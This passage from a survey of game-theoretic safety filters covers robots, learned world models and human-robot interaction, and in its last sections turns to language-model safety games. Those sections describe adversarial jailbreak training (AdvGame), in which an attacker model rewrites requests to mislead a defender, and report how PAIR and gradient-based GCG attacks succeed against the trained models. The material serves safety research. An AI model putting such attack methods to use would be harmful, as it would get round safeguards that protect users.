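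In a harsher simulation test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished filter, then played 1,000 games. The robot avoided failure in only 3% of them, compared with 84% when the disturbances were random. The learned safety controller, acting alone from the same starting states against the same new adversary, avoided failure in 17%. So in at least 140 games, the robot would have avoided failure if the safety controller had acted throughout, but the filter let the task policy take an action that led to failure.

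The filter passed unsafe actions because its adversary missed attacks that another adversary found, which is an example of the asymmetry of errors. Nguyen and colleagues therefore write that the method should not be relied on alone in a system where an eventual failure would be unacceptable.

### Acting in time

A correct test helps little if its result comes too late. In the scalar system, the filter passes a task action of 0 at x = 0.9, and the worst disturbance then moves the state to 1.55. If the filter still uses the old reading, it passes 0 again, and the state can reach 2.525.

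*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots and other physical systems, lists what a safety filter needs besides a correct calculation. The filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback in case the optimiser finds no answer. A filter that switches controllers must also do so early enough to allow for delays in sensing and control, and it needs a rule for handing control back without switching too often.

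Because of such delays, the gameplay filter applied each decision to a block of several control steps. Each match simulated three seconds of motion and ran on one core of a laptop-class processor. The robots sent their state to this computer over a wireless link about 3.5 times a second, and the link accounted for roughly 70% of the delay.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A switch has only two outputs, the task action and the fallback action. If the task policy keeps heading for the edge, the filter can alternate between them, which engineers call *chattering*. Chattering can stop a walking robot from making any progress.

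A barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently. A *control barrier function* is a function that is negative on every failure state and whose rate of decrease the controller can always limit. The value function V can serve as one. The filter then chooses the action u that minimises

|u − u_task|²

subject to the constraint

minimum over d in D of V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ κ(V(x))

Here κ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. If κ(r) = r/2, for example, the value can fall by at most half in one step. A smaller κ allows a faster fall, so the filter behaves more like a switch.

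The table compares the two filters on the scalar system, with κ(r) = r/2. The task policy always proposes 0, and the disturbance is always 0.2.

| Step | State with the switch | Action | State with the barrier | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0 | 1.28 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 1.14 | −1 | 1.44 | −0.84 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.52 | −0.92 |

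The switch jumps between no control and full control, while the barrier filter's correction grows smoothly. With the filter, the distance to the edge halves at every step after the first. But the filter intervenes at more steps than the switch, and in this example it lets the state settle close to the edge, where a disturbance even slightly outside D could cause a failure.

Gradual correction is especially useful when a person is in control. The filter in *Safety with Agency* changes a racing driver's inputs as little as possible and does not use a model of what the driver intends.

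Some filters combine the two ideas. The filter in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) leaves the task action unchanged inside the safe set and makes the smallest sufficient correction at its boundary. Its value network takes laser range measurements as input, so it can respond to new obstacles. The filter uses a simplified model of a four-legged robot and treats the difference from the real motion as a disturbance. The same filter could therefore protect a Unitree Go1 under several walking controllers and planners, and even when a person deliberately steered the robot towards obstacles.

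### A barrier that needs no equations

Checking a barrier constraint usually requires equations for the dynamics. In continuous time, the rate at which a barrier h changes is its gradient times f(x, u, d), so the filter needs both the gradient and f. If the control enters f linearly, the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program, which is fast. Many methods then handle the disturbance by subtracting an upper bound on its effect, which tends to make them too conservative.

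Oh and colleagues avoid the equations by using the critic from adversarial reinforcement learning. Their critic represents

Q(x, u, d) = min { g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

which is the smallest margin now and in the future if the players choose u and d now and play optimally afterwards. The filter, which they call a *robust Q-CBF*, replaces the barrier constraint with

minimum over d in D of Q(x, u, d) ≥ κ(V(x))

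where κ(r) must never exceed r. The dynamics are still present, but only inside Q. In the scalar system at x = 0.95, an action of −0.35 and a disturbance of 0.2 give Q = 0.325. This is exactly half of V(0.95) = 0.65, so the action just passes. A filter that can look up Q and V reaches this conclusion without knowing that the state grows by a factor of 1.5. Training still needs a simulator or a real system that returns the next state, but nobody has to write down how it works.

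The proof that this filter is safe starts from any state x in the maximal robust safe set, where the fallback action has a worst-case Q of V(x). Since κ(V(x)) is at most V(x), this action satisfies the constraint, so the filter always permits at least one action. Any permitted action leads to a state with a value of at least κ(V(x)), which is not negative, so the next state is also in the safe set and the invariance theorem applies. Including the margin g(x) in the definition of Q does not make the constraint stricter, because g(x) is never smaller than V(x).

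This argument covers the entire maximal robust safe set, whereas hand-designed barriers usually protect only part of it. Oh and colleagues measured the difference on the balancing pendulum that they had also solved on a grid. Alan and colleagues had earlier used this barrier for the same pendulum:

h = 1 − 16θ² − 8θω − 4ω²

where θ is the angle in radians and ω is its rate of change. They had not limited the motor's torque, so the barrier is only a rough guide when a limit applies. Oh and colleagues also derived one that takes the limit into account:

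h = cos θ − ½ − √3·ω² / (2(19 − 10√3))

The second barrier's safe set is the hand-derived one from the earlier grid comparison. At the upright position, it allows only about a third of the true speed limit. The first barrier allows 0.5 radians per second there, about half as much as the second. The learned barrier's safe set nearly matched the maximal one from the grid solution.

Oh and colleagues tested each filter against its most damaging disturbance, computed on a grid, in 20 runs that started near the edge of the filter's safe set. All three filters kept the pendulum upright in every run, but the learned barrier let it move much more freely than the others did.

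### Forces of 50 newtons on a simulated robot

The second test used a simulated Go2 with 36 state variables. The robot walked towards a goal under its task policy while an adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons, at any point and in any direction. A trial counted as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground.

Across 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the robust Q-CBF, 38% with a value switch and 16% with no filter. The switch intervened only at the last moment, when an error in the learned value was most likely to cause a failure. It also switched back and forth so rapidly that the robot often made little progress. The robust Q-CBF usually changed the task actions much less than the switch did, and the robot kept walking.

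The proof doesn't extend to this robot, because neither Q nor V is exact and the filter doesn't search all of D. Searching for the worst disturbance within the search for the best action would take too long, so a neural network predicts the worst disturbance for each state and action. Oh and colleagues train this network first against one controller and then against actions from many controllers, because the barrier filter may choose actions that the original controller never would. At best, the network's prediction is a local best response, and a very different disturbance might do more damage.

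The comparison also favours the barrier filter, because the filter predicted the response to each action using the same network that attacked the robot. A new adversary, trained against the finished filter as in the gameplay experiment, would be a harder test. Even against the original adversary, 50 safe trials are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The large difference from the value switch is good evidence that early correction helps when the learned value is imperfect, but the 100% result does not measure worst-case safety.

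### Keeping the task possible

A filter that only prevents failure can also prevent success. A robot in front of a gap is safest if it never jumps. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, extend the barrier filter to tasks in which the robot must reach a target safely and then stay there. They train two value functions in order:

1. The *stay value* identifies the target states from which the robot can remain safely in the target forever, whatever disturbance in D occurs.
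2. The *reach value* identifies the states from which the robot can get to one of those states. It counts entering the rest of the target as a failure.

The second rule matters because a robot that reaches the far side of a gap too fast is in the target but may fall immediately. The filter applies the reach constraint until the robot enters the set that the stay value identifies, and the stay constraint from then on.

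With exact values, this filter keeps the task achievable from almost every state where it is achievable to begin with, provided that the boundary cases have no volume. The filter also guarantees that the robot stays in the right part of the target once it has entered, but not that the robot will complete the task. A task policy that keeps the robot still could leave it in front of the gap forever, even though success always remains possible.

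In simulation, a Go2 had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap while a learned adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. The task policy could only make the robot walk towards the far side. The table compares three barrier filters over 1,000 episodes each.

| What the filter protects | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
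| Safety and reaching the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Safety, reaching and staying | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The filter that protected only safety almost never let the robot cross. The second filter got it across nearly as often as the full filter did, but in about a quarter of all episodes the robot reached the far side and then failed. With the full filter, every safe episode was also successful. The robot still failed in 13% of episodes, so the learned filter falls well short of the exact theorem's guarantee. A real Go2 with the full filter also jumped the gap, landed and stayed upright.

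The same method helped in simulated races between small cars without a disturbance. An overtaking move counted only if the car kept its lead for five seconds. Over 1,000 races, the full filter averaged 9.6 overtaking moves per race and avoided collisions in 98.0% of races. The filter that protected only safety was equally safe but averaged 1.0 overtaking moves per race, because the car usually stayed behind a slower opponent. The filter that protected reaching the lead but not keeping it averaged 3.6 and avoided collisions in 56.8% of races.

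## Choosing the disturbance set, and what a wrong choice costs

Every safety filter checks actions against a disturbance set that somebody had to choose. For the walking robots it was a push of up to 50 newtons, and the theory gives no reason to prefer 50 to 40 or 100. If the set is too small, it leaves out disturbances that will happen, but enlarging it too much makes the filter reject actions that would have been fine.

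### Too large and too small

Both consequences of a wrong choice are easy to calculate for the scalar system x_next = 1.5x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and failure beyond |x| = 3. The table shows the results of the half-width formula for several bounds on d, along with the actions that keep the next state in the safe set when x = 0.5.

| Assumed bound on d | Safe half-width | Actions allowed at x = 0.5 |
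|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | −1 to 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −1 to 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.95 to −0.55 |
| Above 2/3 | Nothing is safe | None |

Raising the assumed disturbance bound by 0.2 shrinks the safe set's half-width by 0.4. At x = 0.5, the controller can safely do nothing if the bound is 0.4, but it has to push back with more than half its strength if the bound is 0.6. At a bound of exactly 2/3, the safe set still extends 0.67 either side of zero, but for any larger bound it is empty. A planner that assumes a bound of 0.7 therefore finds no safe action in any state, even if the real disturbance never exceeds 0.1.

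The opposite error is to set the bound too low. If the controller is designed for a bound of 0.2, x = 1.6 counts as safe. But if the disturbance is 0.5, full control takes the state to 1.9, 2.35 and then 3.025, so the system fails on the third step. The half-width for 0.5 is 1.0, so no controller could have guaranteed safety from 1.6.

A filter that underestimates the disturbance can also let the system fail from states where it could have been kept safe. At x = 0.9, a filter designed for a disturbance of 0.2 lets the task policy apply no control. A disturbance of 0.5 then moves the state to 1.85, and even full control after that only delays failure until the fourth step. A filter designed for 0.5 would have required an action of −0.85 or lower and kept the state within 1.0 indefinitely.

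Designers usually notice an oversized bound at once, because the machine moves slowly or not at all. An undersized bound causes no harm until a disturbance exceeds it, so a designer under pressure to improve performance may be tempted to trim the bound too far.

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it makes machines too cautious to be useful. Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, attributes this caution to the standard methods' use of only the disturbance's range, which ignores anything else a designer may know about it. Most methods that address the objection still plan for the worst case, but use data to rule out disturbances that will not occur at all, or will not occur in that place or that often.

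### Bounds that depend on the state

The disturbance bound can vary with the state. Suppose that disturbances in the scalar system can reach 0.6 in some states. Using that bound everywhere gives a safe interval from −0.8 to 0.8. If measurements show that disturbances stay below 0.2 wherever |x| ≤ 1.4, the whole interval from −1.4 to 1.4 is safe, because full control at 1.4 leads to 1.3 at most.

Fisac and colleagues learn a bound of this kind while the machine operates. Like Sun and Trafalis, they fit a Gaussian process to the part of the motion that the designer's equations leave out. The bound at each state covers the estimate and its uncertainty, so it tightens as data accumulate. The analysis is still worst-case within the bound, but the bound is correct only with high probability.

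They also calculate how long a bound that is correct now will remain correct. Suppose the true disturbance lies a distance m inside the bound at the current state. It then stays inside for at least

m / ((L_d + L_D) · C)

seconds, where C is the fastest the state can move, and L_d and L_D limit how quickly the disturbance and the bound change from one state to another. For m = 0.1, a top speed of 2 metres per second and L_d + L_D = 0.5 per metre, this gives 0.1 seconds.

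The drone never crashed while learning to fly near the ground, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. Both the Gaussian process and the grid solution need much more computation as dimensions are added, so the method suits small systems.

### Sets of probability distributions

Sensor records may give a reasonable estimate of the average gust and how much gusts vary, but not the exact probability of each gust. Yang therefore has the opponent choose a probability distribution instead of a disturbance. The distribution must come from an *ambiguity set*, which contains every distribution that fits what the designer knows, such as all those with a given range, mean and variance. The controller chooses each action to maximise the probability of staying safe, and the opponent sees that action before choosing a distribution to minimise the same probability.

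The value V(x) is now a probability. It is zero outside the desired set, and inside the set it satisfies

V(x) = max over u of [ min over distributions of the average of V(f(x, u, d)) ]

where the V on the right is for one fewer remaining step and equals 1 in the desired set when no steps remain. Yang proves that, under mild conditions, the controller needs neither randomisation nor any memory beyond the current state.

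The gain over an ordinary worst-case analysis can be large. Suppose d in the scalar system can be anything from −1 to 1. A method that uses only this range labels every state unsafe. Suppose we also know from records that d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that |d| exceeds 0.5 is then at most 0.1²/0.5², or 4%, whatever the distribution. While |d| stays within 0.5, the controller can keep |x| within 1. A system that starts within that range stays safe for ten steps with a probability of at least 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. Solving Yang's equation would give a higher figure, because a single larger disturbance rarely causes a failure.

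The drawback is that the guarantee weakens with every step, unlike an invariant set's guarantee. The mean and variance must also be right, and a designer with too little data to estimate the range may not have enough for them either.

The inner minimum is hard to compute because the opponent can choose among infinitely many distributions. For sets defined by means and variances, Yang converts each step exactly into a semi-infinite program, which constraint generation can solve. In numerical tests, the resulting controller tolerated errors in the assumed distribution, while a standard method that relies on a single distribution did not.

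### When one disturbance restricts the next

In Yang's game, the opponent's choice at one step does not limit its later choices. Researchers call a disturbance set *rectangular* when the opponent can choose independently at every state, because the permitted combinations then form a box. Dynamic programming relies on this independence because it gives each state a single value regardless of how the system got there, which works only if the past does not change what the opponent may do next.

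Suppose the van crosses two bridges, each with the losses in the lane table, and the wind blows from the same side all day. The driver can take the centre lane on the first bridge, see which side the wind comes from, and take the better outer lane on the second. The total loss is 5 + 2 = 7 in either wind. A rectangular set lets the wind change between bridges, so the planner calculates a worst-case total of 5 + 5 = 10.

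To find the 7, the planner has to keep track of the wind, which it can do by adding a list of the winds that are still possible to the state. Two winds give three such lists, 20 give more than a million, and a continuous unknown such as a friction coefficient gives infinitely many. This is one reason general sets can be intractable.

The opponent's problem also becomes harder, even when the controller's policy is fixed. Suppose the van must pass two gates, and one guard divides the day between them. The first gate is open with probability a and the second with probability 1 − a, independently, where a is between 0.2 and 0.8. The chance that both are open is a(1 − a), which is at least 16%. With a rectangular set, which omits the link between the gates, the opponent can minimise each probability separately, setting both to 0.2 and lowering the chance to 4%. When many probabilities are linked,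 the opponent must instead minimise a polynomial containing their products, which is NP-hard in general.

Planners therefore often replace the true set with a rectangular one that contains it. The guarantee remains valid because the opponent has only gained options, but the plan is more cautious than it needs to be. In the framework of Fisac and colleagues, the true disturbance is a fixed function of the state, but the opponent in the game can choose a different value each time the drone returns to the same height. Some links between disturbance values are easy to keep, however. To enforce a limit on the total disturbance effort, like the budget in *LEAP-CBF*, the planner only has to add one number to the state, the remaining budget.

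### Calibrating the set inside a world model

A designer who works with a learned world model can't state a range at all, because the state has no physical units. LUCID, the method that Seo and Bajcsy published in October 2026, derives the disturbance set from the model's own uncertainty. The model predicts a probability distribution over the next state, and the opponent may replace this with any distribution that meets two conditions:

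- It is close to the prediction, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
- Nearly all the states it produces resemble those in the training data, according to a separate detector.

For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are k standard deviations apart, the divergence is k²/2. A limit of 2 therefore lets the opponent shift the prediction by up to two standard deviations. That shift is large where the model is unsure and small where it is confident, whereas a limit on ordinary distance would allow the same shift everywhere.

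Seo and Bajcsy set the limit using conformal prediction. They run the model on recorded trajectories it was not trained on and note the largest difference between prediction and outcome on each. With 1,000 trajectories and a target of 99%, the limit is roughly the tenth-largest of these numbers. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 99% chance of staying within the limit at every step. They calibrate the detector's threshold the same way.

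They tested the method on the simulated car whose steering command the disturbance can flip, and on a version in which the disturbance pushes the car at up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction. They computed the correct answer on a grid, using the true dynamics. For each disturbance set, the table gives the share of unsafe states that the system labelled safe ("missed") and the share of safe states that it labelled unsafe ("false alarms").

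| Disturbance set | Flipped steering: missed | False alarms | Pushes: missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated limit | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated limit | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated limit | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Calibrated limit, no detector | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

The pattern is the same as in the scalar system, including the abrupt loss of safe states when the set is too large. The calibrated limit is clearly the best compromise of the three, but using it still left several per cent of the dangers undetected. The 99% applies to the model's predictions, and the value function adds its own errors.

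As a safety filter for the car, LUCID failed in 3.8% of runs with flipped steering and 2.1% with pushes. A filter that used the same world model without a disturbance failed in 11.4% and 21.8%. Taking the worst of ten random predictions also helped, but less, because ten samples often miss the worst plausible outcome.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm tilted one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot could not observe them. One learned task policy succeeded in 44% of runs without a filter, 45% with a filter that ignored disturbances and 73% with LUCID. Without the detector, the disturbance set was too large, and the robot never completed the task but still had safety failures in 43% of runs. This is likely because the filter has no basis for choosing the least dangerous action when every action appears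 to lead to failure.

Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physics settings. LUCID cut the failure rate from 47% to 11% but barely changed the success rate, which went from 33% to 34%. Many runs therefore avoided failure without finishing the task.

They also tested a real robot arm on sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. Tape on the spatula changed the friction. As a filter, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In another test, the robot sampled eight possible action sequences and chose the one with the best outcome under the learned disturbance. Over 20 trials per method, this raised the success rate from 35% to 70%, while choosing by the ordinary prediction brought no improvement.

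The calibration has limits that matter for a worst-case method. The 99% coverage is an average over trajectories like the recorded ones, but the opponent steers the model towards unusual states, where coverage may be lower. Training enforces both conditions with penalties, so the opponent can violate them slightly. The opponent also cannot produce outcomes that the world model has not learned to represent.

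### People as the disturbance

A drone that shares a room with a person cannot use a physical law to predict that person's next step. It may turn left based on a prediction that the person will stop, but the person may keep walking. Christie and Losey therefore treat the person as the worst-case player. As with the wind, the plan also covers someone who is merely distracted or hurried, provided their movements stay within the same limits.

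If the planner considers every movement a person could make, the drone may do nothing except keep away, even though hardly anyone tries to walk into a drone. Someone who can walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds, an area of about 113 square metres. If the person's velocity stays within 0.5 metres per second of a prediction, the area is about 7 square metres.

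Christie and Losey let the designer choose a point between these extremes. Their Monte Carlo solver considers only human action sequences whose squared distance from a predicted sequence is below a set limit. In simulations with one to ten people, a higher limit led to fewer collisions and longer paths. They also tested predictions that people would ignore, avoid or follow the robot against simulated people who did each. Collisions were generally rarest when the prediction matched the behaviour. With the prediction that people would follow it, the robot kept further away but was less likely to reach its goal.

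Limiting the disturbance to a set around a prediction makes the drone less cautious only by trusting the prediction more. The set excludes a person who does something no model foresaw, which is the case that planning against an opponent was meant to cover. Solving the game doesn't determine how far to trust the model, because that is a judgement about people.

### Conversation as a safety game

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose analysing conversations between people and AI systems as the same kind of game. They argue that checking each output by itself is not enough, because harm often depends on what the person does next. The table compares the parts of their game with those of the bridge example.

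| Part of the game | Van on the bridge | AI system in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, heading and speed | The system's internal representation of the conversation and the world |
| Action | Steering | The next words, or an operation such as an online purchase |
| Disturbance | Gust | What the person says or does next |
| Failure set | Off the road | Internal states in which the system judges that the person may have come to serious harm |
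| Disturbance set | Gusts up to a certain strength | What the person might do, given the conversation so far |

In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may choose a metal one and microwave it, so the reply leads to a state from which the opponent can force a failure. Specifying a microwave-safe bowl prevents this.

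The second reply is safe only under an assumption about the child. Bajcsy and Fisac call the disturbance set a "predictive action bound", which depends on the system's current representation of the conversation. A designer could use it to exclude people who knowingly do something harmful after a warning. If the bound allowed every possible human action, the child could ignore the warning, and no reply about microwaves would be safe. The chatbot would then be in the same position as the scalar controller with a bound above 2/3.

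The failure set is just as hard to define. Bajcsy and Fisac want it to represent critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, which they separate from preferences that a system may trade against each other. Some needs could come from society's rules for everyone, and others from common sense the model has already learned. A person could also state a need directly, such as an allergy, or the system could infer one from the person's behaviour. But the true failures are states of the person and the world, and the system can only avoid the ones it recognises, so it would not count a remark that hurts someone who does not show it.

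A system that always chose the safest action would be useless, and Bajcsy and Fisac point out that switching it off would be just as safe. They propose a safety filter that lets an ordinary chatbot answer freely as long as a fallback policy could still keep the conversation safe afterwards. They prove that if the filter's check is accurate and the conversation starts in a safe state, the conversation never enters the system's failure set, whatever the person does within the bound.

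The proposal is a research programme and has no working filter yet. According to the proposal, learned components are expected to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for rare disasters. The proposal also warns that a system able to predict people's long-term reactions could be misused to manipulate them.

### A zero-sum game over finished answers

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, solve a much smaller game each time a language model responds. The model has a short list of candidate answers and a safe fallback, usually a refusal. Each candidate i has a helpfulness score Mᵢ and a risk score Δᵢ, both measured relative to the fallback. By default, the same model supplies the scores: the program asks whether the answer is good and whether it is harmful, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The method then chooses a probability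 πᵢ for each answer:

maximise over π the quantity [ minimum over μ from 0 to β of Σ πᵢMᵢ − μ(Σ πᵢΔᵢ − T) ]

Here T is a risk budget and β is the largest permitted penalty. For the minimising player, μ = 0 is optimal if the average risk is within the budget, and μ = β is optimal if it is over. When β is large enough, the game reduces to a linear program that maximises the average helpfulness while keeping the average risk at or below T.

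Nguyen and Tran-Thanh motivate the game with a user whose intentions may be good or bad. But the minimising player only sets a penalty, and the calculation doesn't represent what a user might do with the answer. So although the method is formally a zero-sum game, it has none of the look-ahead that Bajcsy and Fisac want.

The budget also limits only the average risk, so individual answers can exceed it, as with the coin toss between lanes. Suppose a cautious answer has a helpfulness of 1 and no extra risk, a bold answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a risk of 0.6, and the budget is 0.2. The best mixture gives the bold answer a third of the time, even though its risk is three times the budget. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest always giving the most probable answer when a designer wants repeatable results. With a budget of 0.4, the bold answer would be the most probable, so the system would give it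 every time, at a risk of 0.6.

They do prove that if no risk score is wrong by more than ε, lowering the budget by 2ε keeps the true average risk within the original limit. The 2ε allows for an error of up to ε in the candidate's score and another in the fallback's.

In tests of five models on four benchmarks, the method was best or joint best in 14 of 20 cases. On a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests with 16 prepared responses each, 5.1% of LLaMA-2-7B's answers were harmful with the method, compared with 27.2% with the best alternative. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 41.5%, worse than with every alternative, because the model judged risk poorly.

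With better scores from a separate safety classifier, the linear program chose a safe response to 419 of the 440 requests. Rejecting every answer above a risk threshold and choosing the most helpful of the rest gave a safe response to at most 338. This is good evidence that the selection rule helps when the scores are sound. However, the method handles only one reply at a time, and somebody has to tune the budget for each task.

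### An attacker with its own goal

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGame, which changes the model during training instead. One language model, the attacker, rewrites harmful and harmless requests to mislead a second model, the defender. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. Both models learn at the same time from a judge that compares pairs of responses.

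Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for causing a specific mistake, which is compliance when the request is harmful and deflection when it is harmless. They avoid a zero-sum game because the attacker could win it by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. They argue that the attacker would then learn this easy trick and the defender would get little practice against real attacks. The table simplifies the rewards for a harmful request to single numbers.

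| Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker gets the same reward for gibberish as for harmful compliance in the zero-sum column, but no reward for gibberish in AdvGame. Another judge checks that the rewritten request keeps its original meaning, because the attacker could otherwise win by changing the subject.

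The change gives up the guarantee that a solved zero-sum game provides, which is that the defender gets at least the game's value against every permitted opponent. An equilibrium of AdvGame covers only attackers with those particular goals, and not, for example, one who wants the model to produce gibberish. The loss may be small in practice, since no method can solve the zero-sum game exactly for language models.

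Paulus and colleagues also keep the attacker and defender as separate models. In Self-RedTeam, an earlier zero-sum method, a single model plays both roles. Paulus and colleagues object that a model trained to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender.

On one set of prepared attacks, the original Qwen2.5-7B model gave harmful responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% after Self-RedTeam and 4.7% after AdvGame. Against PAIR, an attack that adapts to the model's replies, the rates were 45.0%, 37.2% and 7.2%. Most scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. These results favour AdvGame as a whole, but we can't isolate the effect of dropping the zero-sum assumption from them, because AdvGame also uses separate models and a different kind of judge.

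Llama-3.1-8B also became safer, but with a larger drop in compliance on harmless requests from the data set used in training, from 98.8% to 69.9%. That is slightly below the 72.8% of Self-RedTeam. On another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

AdvGame also has a disturbance set, though it is implicit. During training, a penalty keeps the attacker's prompts close to ordinary readable text, because searching every possible string would be infeasible. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to construct prompts, typically produces unreadable ones. It succeeded against the AdvGame version of Qwen 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues did not train against such prompts and recommend a separate filter to detect them.
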